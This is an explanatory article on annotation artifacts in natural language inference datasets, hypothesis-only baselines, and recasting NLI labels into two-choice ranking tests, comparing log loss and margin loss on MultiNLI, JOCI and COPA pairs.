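# Turning natural language inference labels into two-choice ranking tests, and what such tests show about shortcuts in language models

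## What is natural language inference, and how can its labels be guessed without the premise?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging one sentence, the hypothesis, on the assumption that another sentence, the premise, is true. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the two cannot both be true, and *neutral* if the premise leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. Older work calls this task recognizing textual entailment.

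Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, because dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the same dogs cannot be running and sitting at once. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the premise leaves open whether the dogs are puppies and whether there is a stick. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) used these four sentences to instruct the people who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a dataset about a hundred times larger than earlier ones of its kind.

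The labels are looser than those of formal logic. They depend on everyday knowledge, such as that fields are outdoors, and a contradiction usually assumes that both sentences describe the same event. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other if they are about the same boat, but the pair is neutral if they may be about different boats. Bowman and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by having both sentences in a pair describe the same photographed scene.

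NLI became a popular test of language understanding because it requires little else. A system does not have to search documents or compose an answer, only work out what two sentences mean, which can involve quantifiers, tense, belief and what a pronoun refers to. Researchers therefore took a high score as evidence of understanding. A high score is not good evidence if a system can find the label without comparing the sentences, and in 2018 several groups showed that this was often possible for the two largest datasets.

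### How crowd workers wrote the sentences

For SNLI, Bowman and colleagues hired about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker read a photo caption from the Flickr30k collection, without seeing the photo, and wrote three new captions, one that was definitely true, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs, with nearly equal numbers of each label because the form asked for one hypothesis of each kind. Hypotheses averaged about 8 words, compared with 14 for premises.

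Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used much the same method on a wider range of text. Their dataset, MultiNLI, takes its premises from ten genres of American English, including fiction, telephone conversations, travel guides and government documents. Its 387 workers produced about 433,000 pairs. Only five of the genres appear in the training data. The test data has a "matched" part from those five and a "mismatched" part from the other five.

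Both teams checked their labels by having four more workers relabel each pair in a sample. In SNLI, at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was lowest for neutral sentences at 0.60, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. Relabelling could not detect correctly labelled sentences whose style gave away the label. Someone who reads "Nobody wears a cap" under a caption about a man in a red cap will correctly answer "contradiction", but has no reason to notice how many other contradictions in the dataset also begin with "Nobody".

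In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) looked for such regularities and called them annotation artifacts, a name still used today. These are patterns that come from how a dataset was written or labelled, and that predict the answer without being part of the task. They suggest that workers relied on a few habits to finish quickly, with different habits for each label.

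An easy way to write a contradiction is to negate part of the premise. Another is to say that the person in the photo is sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. Cats also appear often in contradictions, probably because so many of the captions are about dogs. A poster by Gururangan and colleagues pairs the premise "Three dogs racing on racetrack" with the contradiction "Three cats race on a track."

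For an entailment, workers made the premise vaguer. They rewrote a premise about men and boys playing frisbee in a grassy area as "People play frisbee outdoors." They also called guitars instruments and replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least". A neutral sentence needs something plausible that the premise does not mention, so workers added a purpose, a cause or a descriptive word. One worker wrote that some athletes were huddled "because they are working together", and another described a train as black.

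A hypothesis's length also helps predict its label. In SNLI, neutral hypotheses have a median length of 9 tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral.

The instructions may explain some of these patterns. Their dogs-in-a-field example contains "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick", and Gururangan and colleagues think it primed the workers. The example is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since MultiNLI workers saw different examples for each genre and still wrote negated contradictions and neutral sentences containing "because".

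Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted two-word phrases in the SNLI training data and found that some occur mostly or only with one label. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always with the label contradiction. "Is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times, and 86% of those uses are in contradictions. Phrases strongly associated with the neutral label, such as "practicing for" and "is winning", describe intentions and outcomes that are rarely clear from a photo caption.

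### The hypothesis-only test

To find out how far these patterns go, researchers train a model on the hypotheses alone. The procedure is short:

1. Delete every premise from the training data, keeping each hypothesis and its label.
2. Train an ordinary text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis.
3. Run the classifier on test hypotheses, again without their premises.
4. Compare its accuracy with the majority baseline, the score a system gets by always giving the commonest label.

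Such a classifier is a partial-input model, one that receives only part of each item. If a label depended only on the relation between the sentences, knowing the hypothesis h would not change the probability of any label l, so p(l | h) would equal p(l). With three equally common labels, a classifier that sees only h could not reliably exceed one-third accuracy. Any reliable gain over this baseline means that the hypotheses carry information about the labels. In SNLI and MultiNLI, the premise alone should carry almost none, because annotators originally wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every premise.

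Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple off-the-shelf classifier that uses the words and two-word phrases in a text and largely ignores their order. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test hypotheses correctly, while always choosing the most common label would get 34.3%. On MultiNLI it got 53.9% on the matched part and 52.3% on the mismatched part, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results.

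To see which words were responsible, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) × p(class) ) ]

The fraction compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. If they are unrelated, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. PMI can also be written as log [ p(class | word) / p(class) ]. With three equally common classes, a word that occurs only in contradictions has the maximum PMI with that class, log 3, or about 1.1 in natural logarithms. A word with half its uses in one class has a PMI of log 1.5 with that class, or about 0.4. Rare words can reach the maximum by chance, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before calculating PMI, which pulls the scores of rare words back towards zero.

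The top words largely fit the writing habits: "outdoors" and "instrument" for entailment, "tall" and "because" for neutral, and "nobody" and "sleeping" for contradiction. None of the top words appears in more than about 8% of its class's sentences. A score of 67% must therefore come from many weak cues combined, so deleting a short list of words would not repair the dataset.

The next question was whether models that do receive the premise profit from the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two. Items that fastText had labelled correctly without the premise went into an "easy" part, and the rest into a "hard" part. They then trained three strong NLI models of the time, known as DAM, ESIM and DIIN, on the full training data with premises included. The accuracies, in percent, were:

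| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, easy | MultiNLI matched, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts, but the table supports a somewhat weaker claim. By construction, fastText scores 100% on the easy part and 0% on the hard part, and a model that used only the same cues would score about the same. DIIN gets nearly three quarters of the hard SNLI items right, so it must be using the premise in some way. Its gap of about 20 points between the easy and hard parts could mean that it relies on the cues when they are present, or that some hard items are harder for other reasons, such as odd wording or doubtful labels.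 The split cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Removing the easy items does not work well. If someone removes every contradiction containing "no", the word is left mostly in entailments and neutral sentences, and so becomes a cue for those labels. The easy items also contain real inferences that a model should learn, such as the step from "dog" to "animal". Each item's label is correct, but the cues are spread unevenly across the labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues instead of trying to delete them.

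### Ten datasets

Working at the same time, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test on ten datasets, which they grouped by origin. In *elicited* datasets, people wrote the hypotheses. In *judged* datasets, an automatic procedure produced the pairs and people only labeled them. In *recast* datasets, the task was built automatically from the labels of an existing dataset. The classifier was a neural network that turned the hypothesis into a list of numbers and predicted the label from those. Accuracies are percentages on the test data, except for MultiNLI, where they come from the matched development data.

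| Dataset | Origin | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | elicited | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SciTail | judged | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | judged | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| ADD-1 | judged | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | judged | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | judged | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| SPR | recast | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | recast | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| DPR | recast | 50.0 | 50.0 |

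The classifier beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets. Its relative gains were largest on the two elicited datasets, which fits the explanation about workers' habits, but SPR and FN+ show that a dataset can be predictable even when no one wrote its hypotheses by hand.

The reasons labels can be guessed without the premise differ between datasets. For SNLI, Poliak and colleagues found "give-away" words by calculating p(l | w), the share of word w's occurrences that appear with label l. "Nobody" scored 1.00 for contradiction and "asleep" scored 0.91. In MPE, where the classifier did no better than the baseline, most of the top words scored between 0.5 and 0.7.

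FN+ has few such words, and its cue seems to be bad grammar. Its makers created false hypotheses by swapping in a wrong word, which could produce a sentence like "That is the way the system creations". In a hand-checked sample, 88% of the hypotheses that the classifier correctly labeled entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labeled not entailed.

SPR is a more awkward case. Its hypotheses state properties of an event's participants, such as whether they were sentient. The classifier reached 86.6%, while the best previously published result was 80.6%. It correctly accepted that experts were sentient and rejected the same claim about a campaign. It could give these answers without exploiting annotators' habits, because experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues treat such real-world regularities as a separate category, because using them is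 a fair part of understanding language but not inference from a premise.

They advised reporting the hypothesis-only score as the baseline for every new NLI dataset. On SNLI, the best system they list scored 89.3%, which is 55 points above the majority baseline but only 20 above the hypothesis-only baseline. A third study from the same spring, Tsuchiya's *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (2018), built a statistical test around Naive Bayes, one of the oldest text classifiers, and found that it could also predict SNLI's labels from the hypotheses.

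The classifiers behind these numbers are tiny by present standards, and later ones give somewhat different figures for the same data. Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *PECO*, trained the language model RoBERTa-large on hypotheses alone and got 71.6% on SNLI and about 60% on MultiNLI. Román Jaimes got 61.6% on SNLI with a small model, ELECTRA-Small, which is less than fastText got seven years earlier. A hypothesis-only score therefore depends on the classifier as well as the dataset. It is a lower bound on how predictable the labels are, and a better classifier may raise it.

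For the same reason, a low score on the hypotheses alone is weak evidence that a dataset is free of such cues. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tested two models with 27 billion parameters this way. It reports F1 scores (a measure that combines missed and false detections of a label) of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing, and takes this as a sign that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. But a model that answers "neutral" whenever it has no premise would also get a low F1, even if a classifier trained on the hypotheses could find cues to the labels.

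### A flaw in the data and a habit of the model

An artifact is a property of a dataset, which a given model may or may not use. A shortcut is a rule a model uses that works on the benchmark's data but is not the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish "shortcut opportunities" in the data from the decision rule that a model learns.

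Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy experiment in which they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify them equally well by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing it on new pictures with the same layout could not show which rule it had learned. When they moved the stars and moons to other positions, accuracy fell to chance, so the network had been using position.

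The hypothesis-only test shows that SNLI contains a shortcut, just as noticing that position predicts shape reveals one in the training pictures. The fastText classifier must use this shortcut because it receives only the hypothesis. A model that receives both sentences might use it too, or might compare the sentences properly and arrive at the same labels, and ordinary test accuracy would be the same either way. To tell which it does, we need test items in which the cue no longer predicts the correct answer, as position no longer predicted shape in the moved pictures.

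### Choosing between two sentences

A test can also ask a model to compare sentences instead of labeling them, as NLI does. The best-known early example is the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), a set of 1,000 questions that Roemmele, Bejan and Gordon published in 2011. Each question gives a premise and two alternatives, and asks which alternative is the more plausible cause or effect of the premise. In an example from Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, the premise is that a man broke his toe, and the possible causes are that he got a hole in his sock or that he dropped a hammer on his foot. As Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele (2012) explain about a similar item in *SemEval-2012 Task 7*, both alternatives are conceivable and the premise entails neither, yet people choose easily. Two human raters disagreed on only 26 of the 1,000 questions, which were then replaced. Guessing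 gives 50%, because the correct alternative is equally likely to come first or second, and the best systems of 2012 reached about 65%. Since a model only has to rank one sentence above another, the format needs no boundary between "neutral" and "entailment", and researchers have since turned NLI labels into similar two-way choices. The format alone does not prevent artifacts. The counterpart of the hypothesis-only classifier is a choices-only model, which receives the two alternatives without the premise, and COPA's alternatives were also found to contain cues that such a model can use.

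## How are three inference labels turned into a choice between two sentences?

COPA has only 500 questions for training and 500 for testing, while MultiNLI has hundreds of thousands of labelled hypotheses. In *Learning to Rank for Plausible Plausibility*, Li, Chen and Van Durme (2019) recast MultiNLI as a much larger set of COPA-style questions.

Li and colleagues wanted to compare two loss functions, the measures of a model's error that training reduces. Researchers usually trained NLI and COPA models with log loss. Li and colleagues suspected that it leads a model to score merely plausible sentences as almost certain or almost impossible, and MultiNLI's neutral hypotheses gave them many plausible sentences to test this on. They did not set out to find annotation artifacts, and they report no test in which a model chose without the premise. Their pairs are still useful for studying shortcuts,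 because the same neutral sentence is the right choice in one pair and the wrong one in another.

### From labels to pairs

The recasting takes three steps:

1. Replace each label with a rank: 2 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction.
2. Group the hypotheses that share a premise.
3. Take two hypotheses with different ranks from the same group and store them with their premise as a triple (p, h, h′), where h has the higher rank.

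The model's task is to pick h. Its pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores h above h′.

In an example from Li and colleagues, the premise is "I just stopped where I was." The entailed hypothesis is "I stopped in my tracks", and the contradiction is "I continued on my way." The neutral hypothesis is "I stopped running right where I was", which may be true, but the speaker may also have been walking. These three hypotheses give three pairs:

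| Ranks | Right choice | Wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | I stopped in my tracks | I stopped running right where I was |
| 1 and 0 | I stopped running right where I was | I continued on my way |
| 2 and 0 | I stopped in my tracks | I continued on my way |

Li and colleagues made two datasets this way. If y(p, h) is the rank of hypothesis h under premise p, they are:

MNLI1 = { (p, h, h′) : y(p, h) > y(p, h′) }

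MNLI2 = { (p, h, h′) : the ranks of h and h′ are 2 and 1, or 1 and 0 }

MNLI1 contains all three kinds of pair. Its 410,000 training pairs come from MultiNLI's training data, and its 8,200 test pairs come from the matched development data, so the test premises are new to the model.

MNLI2 leaves out the pairs of an entailment and a contradiction, which Li and colleagues presumed were easier. It has 142,000 training pairs and 130,000 test pairs, all from MultiNLI's training data, and the same premises appear in both sets. Each premise has two remaining pairs, one that its neutral hypothesis wins and one that it loses, and one of these goes into training and the other into the test. If a model trains on the first pair in the table above, where "I stopped running right where I was" loses, its test contains the second pair, where that sentence, now called a flipped neutral, wins. Li and colleagues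 call this design adversarial. Testing on new premises keeps a model from reusing a memorised training pair, while flipped neutrals penalise it for having memorised which neutral sentences won.

MNLI2 has 272,000 pairs, almost exactly two thirds of MNLI1's 410,000 training pairs, which fits the removal of one pair in three. Both datasets depend on the assumption that a neutral sentence is less plausible than an entailment and more plausible than a contradiction, but this is not true of every neutral sentence.

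### Five levels of plausibility

Many MultiNLI contradictions are plainly false, whereas even the wrong alternative in a COPA question is usually conceivable. To get closer to COPA, Li and colleagues also recast the Johns Hopkins Ordinal Common-sense Inference corpus (JOCI), from *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (Zhang, Duh and colleagues, 2016). JOCI has 39,093 pairs of a context and a hypothesis. Three crowd workers rated how likely each hypothesis was to be true during or shortly after the situation described, choosing from 5 (very likely), 4 (likely), 3 (plausible), 2 (technically possible) and 1 (impossible). The median rating became the pair's label.

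For example, if Sam bought a new clock, it is very likely that the clock runs. If Dave found an axe in his garage, it is likely that a car is parked there. If friends go swimming in the ocean, it is impossible that the ocean is carbonated.

Zhang and colleagues wanted the levels to measure how likely a hypothesis is, which an entailment label does not measure. If the premise is that a person flips a coin and the hypothesis is that it comes up heads, a model trained on entailment should assign "not entailed" with full confidence, while a model trained on their scale should assign "plausible" with full confidence. A model's confidence in a label is therefore different from the likelihood of the sentence, which matters when interpreting the scores of Li and colleagues' models.

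Software wrote most of JOCI's hypotheses. One program extracted statements from a large news archive and generalised them into templates, such as one about a person borrowing a book from a library. It then filled the templates with nouns from new contexts. A neural network trained on SNLI's entailments produced a smaller share. Zhang and colleagues removed about a quarter of all hypotheses because workers had marked them as nonsense. They chose automatic generation because people readily agree on many facts they would rarely write down, such as that a dog is larger than a pencil. Automatic generation also avoids the habits of workers who write a sentence to fit a label, although Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier still beat the majority baseline on JOCI.

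Zhang and colleagues also had workers rate 2,976 pairs from SNLI on the five-level scale. The workers mostly rated entailments "very likely", neutral sentences "plausible", and contradictions "impossible" or "technically possible", so the typical sentence for each label fits the order that Li and colleagues assume. In 1,000 pairs from COPA, they rated most alternatives "plausible" or "likely" and almost none "impossible". They rated the correct alternative higher in almost every question. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) still applies the scale, using it to rate the answers to multiple-choice questions one at a time.

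COPA's alternatives are rarely impossible, so Li and colleagues discarded every JOCI hypothesis below level 3. JOCI1 contains all pairs of the remaining hypotheses that differ in level, and JOCI2 contains only the pairs one level apart.

| Dataset | Ranks or levels paired | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI1 | 2–1, 1–0, 2–0 | 410,000 | 8,200 |
| MNLI2 | 2–1, 1–0 | 142,000 | 130,000 |
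| JOCI1 | 5–4, 4–3, 5–3 | 8,700 | 3,000 |
| JOCI2 | 5–4, 4–3 | 2,300 | 1,900 |
| COPA | right–wrong | 500 | 500 |

### Log loss and margin loss

Li and colleagues used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They joined the premise and one hypothesis into a single text, fed it to BERT, and added a final layer that turned BERT's output into one number, the score F(p, h). BERT processed the two hypotheses of a pair separately, so a neutral sentence has the same score whichever hypothesis it is paired with. The two scores are compared only in the loss.

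Log loss first converts the two scores into shares that add up to 1:

P(h | p) = exp F(p, h) / ( exp F(p, h) + exp F(p, h′) )

The loss is −log P(h | p), which is small when the better hypothesis has a share close to 1. If d is the gap between the scores, F(p, h) − F(p, h′), then that share is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) and the loss is log(1 + e^(−d)). The loss depends only on the gap, so adding the same number to both scores doesn't change it.

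This is the form of the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of pairwise comparisons. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the standard way to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers based on which answers people preferred. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) notes that researchers who train ranking systems often use the same loss without naming the model.

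Margin loss asks only that the better hypothesis lead by a fixed amount ξ, the margin:

L = (1/N) Σ max{ 0, ξ − F(p, h) + F(p, h′) }

The sum runs over all N pairs. For each pair, the loss is ξ − d when the gap d is smaller than ξ, and zero otherwise. Li and colleagues set ξ to 0.2 for the MultiNLI and JOCI pairs and to 0.37 for COPA.

Training changes the scores in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is how much the loss falls when the gap grows slightly. For log loss the slope is 1 / (1 + e^d), which shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. For margin loss it is 1 below the margin and 0 above it. With ξ at 0.2, the values are:

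| Gap d | Share of the better hypothesis | Log loss | Slope of log loss | Margin loss | Slope of margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.644 | 0.48 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0 |

Margin loss falls to zero once the gap reaches 0.2, which the formula for P converts into shares of 55% and 45%. Log loss keeps falling as the gap grows. If a model already puts every training pair in the right order, doubling all its scores lowers the log loss, so no finite set of scores minimizes it. The same problem arises when developers train chatbots directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) points out that driving the preferred answer's share to 1 would take an infinite gap. *From Approximation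 to Emergence* (2026) notes that a loss with a finite margin behaves differently on data that a model can separate cleanly. Li and colleagues trained for at most three passes through the data, which kept the gaps finite.

Log loss does not always lead to extreme scores. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between certain pairs, and sentence A is the right choice in 70% of them and sentence B in the other 30%. The average log loss is then lowest when A's share is 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.85. Scores in the recast data become extreme because every pair has a single winner and the model can usually identify it.

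In the same situation, the average margin loss is lowest at a gap of ξ, whether A wins 55% of the time or 95%. Below ξ, widening the gap lowers the total loss on the pairs where A wins by more than it raises the total loss on the others. Above ξ, it only raises the loss on the others. The gap under margin loss therefore shows which sentence wins more often, but not how much more often.

This weakens Li and colleagues' case for margin loss. They tentatively suggest that its scores are better calibrated, in a loose sense. Calibration normally means that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, which is a goal of log loss but not of margin loss.

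### Equal accuracy, different scores

These are the pairwise accuracies that Li and colleagues report, in percent:

| Dataset | Log loss | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI1 | 93.6 | 93.4 |
| MNLI2 | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| JOCI1 | 86.6 | 86.9 |
| JOCI2 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| COPA | 73.4 | 75.4 |

The losses nearly tied on the MultiNLI pairs, differing by about 16 pairs out of 8,200 on MNLI1 and not at all on MNLI2. Margin loss got roughly 27 more pairs right out of 1,900 on JOCI2, and 10 more questions right out of 500 on COPA. Li and colleagues call the COPA improvement significant, but they report neither a significance test nor repeated training runs.

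Repeated runs matter because accuracy on a dataset as small as COPA can vary greatly with the random starting values of the final layer. In *Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need*, Tamborrino, Pellicanò and colleagues (2020) trained a larger model, RoBERTa-large, on COPA with log loss from 20 random starts, and its test accuracy had a standard deviation of 12.8 percentage points. BERT may have been steadier, but one run per loss is too few to establish a two-point lead. Tamborrino and colleagues' best margin-loss classifier also beat their best log-loss classifier by about two points, although the two received differently formatted text. Their own scoring method, which also used margin loss, reached 92.4%. Li and colleagues' 75.4%, a record in 2019 among the results they counted, was surpassed within a year.

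The clearer difference was in how the models spread their scores. Li and colleagues converted the scores of all hypotheses under a premise into shares that add up to 1. With log loss, most shares were close to 0 or 1. With margin loss, they were spread out in between, with entailments generally highest, neutral sentences in the middle and contradictions lowest. Two MultiNLI premises show the pattern, one of them the sentence about stopping and the other a statement that an organisation must align its activities with its mission:

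| Premise | Hypothesis | Log loss | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | entailment | 0.919 | 0.568 |
| Stopping | neutral | 0.0807 | 0.358 |
| Stopping | contradiction | 0.0000000171 | 0.0739 |
| Organisation | entailment | 0.505 | 0.555 |
| Organisation | neutral | 0.495 | 0.257 |
| Organisation | contradiction | 0.0000348 | 0.187 |

Under log loss, one neutral sentence scores 0.0807, far below the entailment, and the other scores 0.495, almost level with it. Li and colleagues interpret this as the behaviour they had predicted, in which the model can order the pairs correctly while placing neutral sentences at either extreme.

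But a sentence's share also depends on the sentences it is compared with. The shares for the first premise imply that the neutral sentence's score is about 2.4 below the entailment's and about 15.4 above the contradiction's. If it were compared only with the contradiction, its share would be 0.9999998. Its share of 0.0807 means only that the entailment is a stronger candidate, not that the model treats "I stopped running right where I was" as improbable.

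The same ambiguity affects the COPA examples. One asks whether a girl landed in the pool because she jumped off the diving board or because she ran on the pool deck. Log loss gives these choices scores of 0.972 and 0.028, while margin loss gives them 0.520 and 0.480. Li and colleagues find the log-loss scores unreasonable and the margin-loss scores much more rational. They may be right if the scores are meant to estimate how plausible each cause is, but 0.972 looks better than 0.520 as an estimate of how likely people are to choose the first cause, since COPA's raters almost always agreed on the answer.

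Deciding which spread is more reasonable would require human ratings of the single sentences, and Li and colleagues collected none. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) later collected such ratings for part of COPA in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*. They split each of 105 questions about effects into two items and had 25 to 30 people rate every item from 0 to 100. Many ratings fell between the extremes. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched people fairly well on very likely and very unlikely sentences but rarely gave ratings in the middle of the scale.

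Extreme judgments of plausible sentences are therefore still common in much stronger models, although a model's stated probability differs from a score from a ranking loss. How common they are also depends on the wording of the request. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) compared asking for one probability with asking for five weighted estimates, using sentences derived from SNLI and 15 model set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Asking for five estimates lowered the share of answers at the ends of the scale in every set-up, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points.

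### Ranking more than two explanations

Researchers soon applied ranking to abductive inference, which is reasoning from observations to the most plausible explanation. In the usual test, a model receives two observations and chooses between two hypotheses about what happened in between. For example, if Arya leaves a window open and comes home to a mess, a thief may have broken in or a cat may have slipped in. Zhu, Pang and colleagues (2020) argued in *L2R²*, much as Li and colleagues had, that this task should be treated as ranking because every hypothesis has some chance of being true.

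They worked with ART, a dataset of about 20,000 pairs of observations and over 200,000 hypotheses. Its questions offer two hypotheses each, but many questions share the same observations. Zhu and colleagues merged these into sets averaging 13.41 hypotheses, of which 4.05 were plausible. They gave each hypothesis a target score equal to the share of its appearances in which it had been the right answer. Then they trained three models with six ranking losses. Three of these losses work on pairs, including the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−d)), and the hinge loss, which is margin loss with a margin of 1. The other three work on the whole set. One of them, the likelihood loss, rewards a model for making the correct order probable. These are accuracies on the development data, in percent:

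| Model | Original two-choice training | Logistic | Hinge | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 57.98 | 58.86 | 58.88 | 59.10 |
| BERT-large | 67.75 | 72.26 | 72.45 | 73.30 |
| RoBERTa-large | 85.64 | 87.86 | 87.92 | 88.12 |

The logistic and hinge columns differ by at most 0.2 points, matching the tie that Li and colleagues found on MultiNLI. The improvement over the original training must come from something else, since log loss on two choices is already the logistic loss on one pair. Zhu and colleagues describe the original training as a special case of ranking and attribute part of the gain to using the full set of pairs, which compares each hypothesis with every rival that has a different target score instead of only one. Their best system, RoBERTa-large with a different whole-set loss, scored 86.81% on the test data, compared with 83.91% for ordinary RoBERTa-large and 92.90%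 for people.

Zhu and colleagues also report less extreme scores. In one item, Tili wants to escape from prison, and guards later stop and punish the attempt. The right hypothesis is that Tili ran for the prison gate one night, and the wrong one is that Doug formulated a plan. BERT-large with the original training gave the right hypothesis 0.0024 and the wrong one 0.9976. With the likelihood loss, the scores were 0.5891 and 0.4109. The likelihood loss is itself a log loss, applied to a whole ranking, so moderate scores are possible without a margin. In this case they may be partly due to the larger sets of hypotheses, which Zhu and colleagues did not test separately.

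### From rankings to probabilities

A ranking does not show how likely either sentence is. Two hypotheses with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 have the same order as two with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. In *Always Tell Me The Odds*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) combined rankings with direct estimates of probability. They wanted a model that reads a context and a statement and gives the probability that the statement is true.

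They divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and assigned each bin b_j its own token t_j, a symbol that the language model can produce. The estimate is the average of the bins' values f(b_j), weighted by the probability that the model gives each token:

ŷ = Σ f(b_j) · p(t_j | x)

Here x is the context together with the statement. If the model places half its weight on a bin with a value of 0.6 and half on one with a value of 0.8, the estimate is 0.7.

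The training data came from three sources. The smallest was UNLI, a part of SNLI for which people had given probabilities instead of labels. For two other NLI datasets, four language models proposed probabilities with their reasoning, and where they disagreed widely another model judged the reasoning. The third source consisted of pairs with a known order but no known probabilities. Some came from δ-NLI, in which a new piece of information makes a hypothesis more or less likely, and others from HellaSwag, in which one continuation of a text is more plausible than the others. On these pairs, Wang and colleagues used margin loss, citing Li and colleagues:

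L = max{ 0, δ − sgn(y₁ − y₂) · (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂) }

The term sgn(y₁ − y₂) is +1 if the first item should have the higher probability and −1 if the second should, and δ is the margin. The gap is now a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1.

Comparing two versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model, both trained on the human and machine-made probabilities, shows the effect of the ranking data. The rows for UNLI and Circa (a dataset of indirect answers to yes-or-no questions) show rank correlation with the reference probabilities, and the other rows show accuracy in percent.

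| Test | Without rankings | With rankings | Pairs from this dataset in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNLI | 0.812 | 0.812 | no |
| Circa | 0.564 | 0.747 | no |
| COPA | 87.9 | 89.3 | no |
| δ-NLI, SNLI part | 86.0 | 88.9 | yes |
| δ-NLI, ATOMIC part | 81.2 | 87.6 | yes |
| HellaSwag | 75.5 | 95.7 | yes |

The 20-point gain on HellaSwag mostly shows that training on HellaSwag pairs helps with its test pairs. COPA is a fairer check, and the gain there is 1.4 points. Performance on Circa improved much more, even though none of the training pairs came from it. Agreement with people's probabilities on UNLI did not change.

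Wang and colleagues cite the 2019 paper as evidence that margin loss makes probability estimates less overconfident. Li and colleagues had shown that it makes scores less extreme, but they had not compared those scores with how often the sentences were true. Wang and colleagues' analysis explains why they did not rely on margin loss alone. When margin loss raises an estimate, it adds most to the bins farthest above the current one, so a model can rank two items correctly while their individual probabilities drift. To limit this drift, they kept a separate loss on the human and machine-made probabilities.

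They also tried to obtain probabilities from comparisons alone. Two language models judged which of two premise–hypothesis pairs, drawn from neutral items in UNLI, had the more probable hypothesis, and a rating system originally built for games turned many of these judgments into a ranking. The rankings correlated with people's ratings at 0.642 and 0.699. Asking the same models directly for a probability gave higher correlations, 0.687 and 0.741. Wang and colleagues think the comparisons were hard because the two items were unrelated. The pairs that Li and colleagues built avoid this difficulty because both hypotheses share a premise.

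## What do unseen premises and flipped neutral sentences rule out?

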